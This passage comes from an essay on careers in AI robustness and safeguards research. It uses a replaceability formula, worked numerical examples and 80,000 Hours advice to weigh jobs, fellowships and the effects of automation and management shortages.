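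These weaknesses also limit what safeguards on closed models can achieve. The institute puts the lag between closed and open models at four to eight months. At that lag, the safeguard in the earlier example is worth between 0.33b and 0.67b per generation of models, instead of 0.75b, where b is the harm it prevents in a year.

Few people seem to work on the problem. Arb Research lists only five outputs on reducing harm from open weights, against 57 from people attacking models. Some of this neglect may be justified. The EA Forum essay *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* examines whether tamper-resistant safeguards could reduce the risk of biological catastrophe at all. Even a method that worked would need developers willing to use it, and Arb Research reports that Chinese companies, which release many of the leading open models, often make no attempt at ordinary safeguards.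 A researcher would be hard to replace, but might spend years on a method that the relevant developers ignore. The case for this work is stronger for someone who can make protection possible with very little extra expense or effort for developers, or who expects governments to require it.

### Reassigned engineers and automated researchers

Companies can also staff this kind of work by reassigning employees instead of hiring. In 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. That is more than Arb Research's minimum estimate of 100 people working on safeguards worldwide.

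Few of the 150 may have worked on jailbreaks, since security in this sense usually means keeping intruders out of a company's systems, and reliability means keeping its services running. If 15 of them joined a safeguards field of 100 people, the 1/N rule would lower the value of the next recruit by about 13%. The move matters more because it implies that the runner-up for an engineering post on a filter team may be someone who already works at the company and would transfer if the post stayed empty.

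The role formula shows the effect. Let V be 100 and A be 30, and suppose the company is 95% certain to fill the post by moving a product engineer whose ordinary work the applicant values at zero. If the engineer would do the job 80% as well, the applicant's net impact is 100 − 76 − 30 = −6, and she should take her best alternative. If the job needs experience of attacking language models and the engineer would do it half as well, the result is 100 − 47.5 − 30 = 22.5. (These numbers are invented.)

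AI systems may be an even cheaper substitute. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, working autonomously, had trained models to do better on public benchmarks for each of ten categories of alignment failure, without making the models less capable.

This result extends only partly to robustness, because a benchmark is a fixed test. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked excellent on such tests, and a fix that Claude finds by improving a benchmark score could fail in the same way. The experiment therefore shows that Claude can do one kind of research, which is to take a known failure with an agreed score and try training methods until the score improves. Many papers that propose defences are of this kind, so the researchers who write them now also compete with Claude.

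Finding attacks is becoming easier to automate as well. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues wrote that expert humans still routinely beat automated methods at finding jailbreaks. Four months later the UK AI Security Institute announced its automated attack on the best-defended systems. One technique does not make human testers unnecessary, and somebody still has to decide which harms to test for and whether an answer would really help an attacker. But a person who trains for several years mainly to find jailbreaks by hand runs a considerable risk that software will do it better by the time they finish.

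## 2025 and 2026: what career advisers recommend, and a choice worked through

80,000 Hours put robustness in the title of its 2018 guide for engineers. Its main page for people considering this kind of career, *AI safety technical research*, now gives robustness just one bullet point in a list of eight approaches to making AI safe. 80,000 Hours doesn't say whether robustness is more or less crowded than the other seven, or what sort of person should choose it.

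### One bullet point

The bullet point is mostly about distribution shift. 80,000 Hours describes the aim as making sure that a neural network behaves the same way on new inputs, and refers readers to the research agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues. A separate bullet point covers training models to be hard to misuse. In its description of academic work, 80,000 Hours also names adversarial examples as a subject that could be highly relevant to preventing a catastrophe, even when the researchers don't present it that way.

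80,000 Hours first published this review in June 2023, a month before Zou and colleagues released their automated jailbreaks, and updated it in 2024. The update describes robustness in the same words as the original, which 80,000 Hours also posted on the EA Forum as *AI safety technical research career review*. Neither the jailbreaks nor the filters companies built in response have changed that part of the advice.

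Both versions call technical safety research "highly neglected", and both rely on a 2022 estimate of about 300 people, with a 90% confidence interval from 76 to 536. Under the 1/N rule, one more person would be worth seven times as much at the bottom of that range as at the top. The more recent count of about 620 full-time equivalents in 2025 is above that range. If it measures roughly the same thing, an extra person is now worth about half what the older figure implies. Neither number is much use for judging how neglected robustness research is, because the 2022 estimate covers every technical approach to existential risk and leaves out most people who write papers on adversarial examples.

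80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* (2025) covers the problem that many robustness researchers now work on. It lists four measures: models that refuse to help with weapons, AI systems that screen DNA orders, monitoring for attempted misuse, and limits on who can use the most dangerous capabilities. 80,000 Hours notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have already built some of these, but doesn't discuss how many people work on them. It refers readers who want a technical career in the area back to the general review.

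Safeguards also address only part of what 80,000 Hours fears from misuse. It thinks large companies and governments are more likely than terrorists or rogue states to control AI that can create new weapons, though terrorists might jailbreak a model, steal one or use an open one. Its website menu lists catastrophic misuse among "emerging priorities", while loss of control and engineered pandemics are "core problems". But someone who builds filters for biological questions could reasonably say they work on pandemics.

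A fourth page, 80,000 Hours' *AI security* (2026), is more specific about who is in short supply.

| Page | Robustness | Neglectedness | Personal fit | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical review, 2023 | One approach among several | About 300 people in the whole field | Probably matters most for impact | Excellent training, some risk of doing harm |
| Technical review, current | Same description | Same figure, now dated to 2022 | Same | Same |
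| Catastrophic misuse, 2025 | Refusals, monitoring and access controls | Not discussed | Not discussed | Some safeguards already in place |
| AI security, 2026 | Jailbreaks and red-teaming, among many other topics | Security experience is scarce within AI safety | Much better for people with security experience | Especially suitable for work against outside attackers |

Replaceability has almost disappeared from the advice. The 80,000 Hours topic archive has nine items on replaceability and 91 on technical safety research. The newest item on replaceability is the November 2020 podcast with Koehler and Todd. The organisation's series on the foundations of its advice has separate headings for comparative advantage and coordination, but none for replaceability.

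Benjamin Todd published a new edition of his careers book, *80,000 Hours*, in 2026. In an interview about it that May, he said that being a doctor has less impact than people might think (Hoover Institution, *Making Your 80,000 Hours Count*, 2026), a conclusion also drawn from the old surgeon example. In another interview the next day, summarised in Qureshi (2026), Todd argued that AI research and development could be automated within a few years. A new graduate has much less influence than a senior official, so people have to weigh their career stage against the urgency of the risks. This advice is about when to act and applies whether or not somebody else would take the job.

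### Too few managers

80,000 Hours reports that skilled researchers and engineers are badly needed but that jobs are very hard to get, and it attributes this to a shortage of managers. Suppose an organisation has money for twelve junior researchers, but its managers can supervise only six. Another good junior applicant cannot increase the total, because she would take a place that would otherwise go to someone else. A new manager who can supervise four people lets the organisation hire four more junior researchers.

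The junior applicant's q, the chance that the employer would fill the role without her, is therefore close to 1. D, the value of what the runner-up does instead, is likely to be low if other organisations have the same shortage. The manager's V includes much of the work of four people who would not otherwise have been there.

80,000 Hours similarly thinks that people who lead research probably have more impact than those who carry it out, although it expects personal fit to matter more than the type of role. The vast majority of research leads have a doctorate, which takes four to six years. Someone who starts one in October 2026 would finish between 2030 and 2032, which is a long time to wait if Todd is right about automation.

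80,000 Hours gives several reasons not to worry much about the delay from doing a doctorate. Differences in fit usually matter more than the loss from starting later, doctoral students can do useful research, and they can leave if the risks become more urgent. This seems convincing for a student whose supervisor will let her test current safeguards from the first year, but less so for one who would spend those years on image classifiers before moving to a more urgent problem.

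People who want to carry out research without leading it can often apply sooner. Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably interview an engineer who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to interview anyone who, in a few weeks, could add a complex feature to a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one.

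These standards are consistent with Todd's 2020 remark that a sufficiently skilled person could usually get a job in AI safety research. But an interview often doesn't lead to an offer, and both employers' statements date from 2023 or earlier. In February 2026, Willison highlighted Carlini's account of building a compiler, a substantial piece of software, with a team of Claude agents. Writing a complex feature in a few weeks is probably much weaker evidence of ability now, and more applicants can do it.

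### Where employers struggle to hire

AI security has a different shortage. According to 80,000 Hours, AI safety organisations have many people who understand AI but few who have defended computer systems professionally. It advises these organisations to hire security specialists and let them learn about AI on the job, because security skills take longer to acquire. This is an argument from comparative advantage, since either group could learn the other's subject but security specialists would need less time.

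80,000 Hours thinks the need is most acute in infrastructure security, hardware, and verification (checking that companies and governments keep to agreements about AI), and for the rare people who combine deep security experience with a real understanding of modern machine learning. *The AI infrastructure security shortlist*, a list of projects to protect the systems that run AI, describes a similar need for experienced security engineers, engineers who build AI infrastructure, people who develop standards, and founders.

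Robustness overlaps with this list but is not the main item on it. 80,000 Hours counts red-teaming among the valuable skills and mentions jailbreaks as one of the attacks that security work could help prevent. But someone whose only experience is with adversarial examples is not the kind of specialist that most of these employers lack. 80,000 Hours also warns that many jobs with "AI security" in the title are conventional security jobs with AI tools, which are useful but "much less neglected". Many people already work on preventing modest harms from current models.

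These judgements come from advisers who talk to employers, and they would be more useful with figures for how long posts stay empty. A general shortage also doesn't mean that a particular post is hard to fill. 80,000 Hours says the field has far more junior than senior talent, so senior and beginner vacancies may attract very different applicants.

### Reading applicant numbers

80,000 Hours suggests fellowships such as MATS, Astra and SPAR for people early in their careers, and the Anthropic Fellows programme for experienced professionals. A fellowship that receives hundreds of applications will almost certainly fill every place, so q is close to 1. The number of applications is much weaker evidence of V′, how well the runner-up would do. As in Wiblin's example of an employer hiring ten people at once, the relevant difference in a programme with 50 places is between the fiftieth and fifty-first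 candidates, who are probably very similar.

Acceptance rates can also make the competition look stronger than it is. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same four fellowships, which have 50 places each. Every fellowship accepts 5% of its applicants, but if nobody takes two places, 200 of the 1,000 people (20%) get in. The runner-up at one fellowship may well have an offer from another. That makes D higher and each place more valuable than one would guess from the 5% rate.

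The number of robustness places on a programme is a similarly rough guide to how important its organisers think the subject is. In a mentored programme such as MATS, the number depends partly on which researchers have time to supervise. Ten robustness places might mean that the organisers prioritise the area, or that two experienced red-teamers were free that summer.

With an ordinary job, an applicant can ask how often the employer has failed to fill similar posts, but the share of posts filled is a slightly wrong estimate of q. Suppose an employer has held ten hiring rounds. It found nobody good enough in three, exactly one acceptable candidate in four, and several in the other three. It filled 70% of the posts, which might suggest a q of 0.7.

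But an applicant with an offer already knows that this round has produced at least one acceptable candidate. That leaves seven comparable rounds, and the employer could have hired somebody else in only three of them, so the better estimate of q is 3/7, or about 0.43. It should be higher if the employer would advertise again and find someone a few months later, in which case declining would mostly just delay the hire.

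### Why Carlini moved to Anthropic

Researchers who explain their own career moves don't necessarily reason in these terms. In March, Carlini (2025) announced in *Career Update* that he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years to spend a year at Anthropic, where he would continue his work on attacks against machine learning systems.

He believed that research on security flaws should be open by default and written for scientists, and he complained that DeepMind's leadership had made it steadily harder to get papers approved. He had kept publishing only because he was willing to force his papers through approval. In the formula, the same person doing the same research had a lower V at a company that made it hard to share the results.

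Carlini had two other options. He could start a security nonprofit, for which he had several potential funders, or apply for a university post. He gave three reasons for choosing Anthropic:

- He could influence the design of leading models before the company released them, which he thought would give him the most impact in the near term. This was his most important reason.
- He was better at doing technical work than at advising other people on how to do it, and both alternatives required skills he didn't think he had.
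- He could leave after two months if the job went badly. With a nonprofit or a university post, he would have felt obliged to stay for two or three years to avoid wasting donors' money or other people's time.

The second reason is close to comparative advantage, and Carlini used the word "differentially". He did not discuss who would do the work at Anthropic if he didn't join. The nonprofit may have looked better on that question, since an organisation probably won't exist without the person about to found it. But this advantage matters little if the founder would run it badly.

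A simple calculation illustrates the third reason. Suppose a job is equally likely to be worth 100 units a year or nothing, and the person has a fallback worth 40 a year. If they must stay for two years, the expected value is half of 200, or 100. If they can leave a bad job after two months, they get about 73 units from 22 months of the fallback, which raises the expected value to about 137. A reversible job can therefore be the better choice even if an irreversible one looks slightly more valuable at the start.

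Carlini's account is unusually detailed, but other applicants should be careful about copying his decision. He spent well over twenty hours talking to people at Anthropic, from its founders to its junior researchers, about whether he could publish. He acknowledged that he had received special treatment and did not know whether anyone else would get the same assurances. A newcomer at the same company may work on the product and have no say in what gets published, though Carlini pointed out that every company needs people in that role.

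### The engineer in Seattle

A few years ago, a software engineer at one of the largest technology companies described a career choice on the EA Forum. The engineer worried about existential risk from AI but did not want to leave the Seattle area or do a doctorate. The engineer's job involved no machine learning, so the engineer planned to study it independently for a year. Then a position opened on a new team that would research attacks on machine learning systems and build security products to stop them.

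The replies were encouraging. One person thought that the work would be useful in itself and good training, and that it was unrealistic to expect everyone to join a top AI laboratory. Another agreed that adversarial examples were relevant to long-term safety, but said the value of most machine learning research depended on the choice of project. A third suggested joining a safety research organisation as a software engineer, since these organisations needed good engineers, paid well and did not require machine learning experience. None of them asked who would join the team if the engineer declined.

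The role formula from the first section, **V + qD − qV′ − A**, can fill that gap. A is the value of the applicant's best alternative. All the numbers here are invented. The company is large and the team is new, so the assumed chance that somebody else would take the place (q) is 90%. The engineer's direct work is worth 20 units (V) and the runner-up's is worth 18 (V′). The runner-up would otherwise build ordinary products, worth 2 units by the engineer's values (D).

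The job also builds career capital, worth 25 units if the engineer later moves into safety research, which brings V to 45. The runner-up would learn the same skills but probably never use them for safety, so V′ stays at 18. Staying put and studying for a year is worth 10. The result is 45 + 1.8 − 16.2 − 10 = 20.6, so the engineer should join the team.

Most of that gain comes from learning. If we ignore career capital for both options, the job is worth only 5.6 more than staying put, because somebody else would otherwise do nearly all of the direct work. For the same reason, the result depends little on whether the team's products protect anything important. Halving the value of everyone's direct work lowers the result only from 20.6 to 18.7.

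The engineer's later plans matter much more. An engineer who stays on the team and never uses the skills elsewhere loses the 25 units, and the result falls to −4.4. In 2026, 80,000 Hours considers security experience scarcer than knowledge of AI, which strengthens the case for joining the team as training. Its advice also weakens the case for staying, because a team that sells security products may be doing the conventional work that 80,000 Hours considers less neglected.

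The third reply also changes the answer if it leads to an offer. If a safety organisation offered the engineer a job worth 40 units that could be done remotely from Seattle, A would rise to 40 and the security team would come out at −9.4. 80,000 Hours says remote work is increasingly possible at research organisations, so this is worth checking.

If the engineer had only a chance of such a job, turning down the security team to apply for it, and studying if rejected, would be the better plan only if the chance of success were above 69%. Even then, it might be better to join the team and apply from there, since the new experience should improve the application.

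### A specialist, a graduate and a vision researcher

Other people would have different skills and face different jobs. This table, which again uses invented numbers, lists each person twice and changes only one input.

| Applicant and role | V | V′ | q | D | A | Net impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security specialist, hard-to-fill post testing safeguards | 80 | 60 | 0.2 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
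| Security specialist, same post but easy to fill | 80 | 60 | 0.9 | 10 | 40 | −5 |
| New graduate, runner-up finds another fellowship | 40 | 38 | 1 | 30 | 10 | 22 |
| New graduate, runner-up leaves the field | 40 | 38 | 1 | 5 | 10 | −3 |
| Vision researcher, tests deployed monitors | 60 | 25 | 0.9 | 10 | 12 | 34.5 |
| Vision researcher, adapts an image defence | 15 | 25 | 0.9 | 10 | 12 | −10.5 |

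The **security specialist** already has a valuable job, perhaps protecting a company's models from theft, and should leave it only if the safeguards team would struggle to find somebody else. The two options are equal when q is 0.8. This specialist has the most to gain from asking about earlier hiring rounds. Having scarce skills isn't enough reason to move, because the specialist is probably hard to replace in the present job too, and A has to reflect that.

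For the **new graduate**, the better choice depends on what the runner-up would do if rejected. If he declines the fellowship, she takes it and he does something else, for a total of 38 + 10 = 48 units. If he accepts and she finds another fellowship, they produce 40 + 30 = 70. But if she would leave the field after a rejection, the total from accepting is only 45, and he should decline.

Career capital doesn't justify the fellowship the way it did the engineer's job, because the runner-up also wants to work on safety and would use the training in the same way. He can't observe what she would do, but the organisers may know what happened to people they narrowly rejected in earlier years. If he is unsure, he also has little to lose by accepting, because the difference is only −3. If he thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected result is 9.5.

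The **vision researcher** has been offered a university post where she can choose her own topic. Her experience of breaking image defences could help her find out whether a deployed monitor works. 80,000 Hours now lists Dawn Song, who made a similar move from images to language models, among the leading researchers in AI security. But if the vision researcher uses the post to adapt another image defence to text and tests it on the usual attacks, the other candidate would probably have done better. The second reply to the engineer applies most to her, because she chooses the project and her choice changes V by 45 units.

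If her employer set the topic, V and V′ would be much closer together, and her experience would matter only as far as it helped her do the assigned work better than the next candidate.

### When the job may also do harm

80,000 Hours considers the risk of doing harm the most important drawback of a career in technical safety. People who join an AI company to gain experience may help it build more capable models. Researchers also disagree strongly about which safety methods help, and some think certain approaches increase the danger. A robustness researcher might, as Critch feared, help a company release a risky system sooner.

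Suppose the job causes harm H whoever does it. The harm reduces both V and V′, so the applicant should subtract (1 − q)H from the net impact. If H is 30, the security specialist loses only 3 units in the easy-to-fill post, because most of the harm would happen anyway. In the hard-to-fill post, the loss is 24, which reduces the net impact from 30 to 6. If H is 40, the net impact of taking the hard-to-fill post becomes negative, and the specialist should decline it.

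A post that nobody else would fill therefore makes its holder responsible for more of the harm as well as more of the good. In the easy-to-fill post, the calculation leads to the excuse Todd criticised in 2015, that a harmful job hardly matters because somebody else would do it. The arithmetic is correct if only consequences count and q is close to 1. But an applicant who wants the job is tempted to overestimate q when thinking about the harm and underestimate it when thinking about the good. Using the same figure for both at least prevents that. People who think it is wrong to take part in serious harm, even if it would happen without them, should count H in full.
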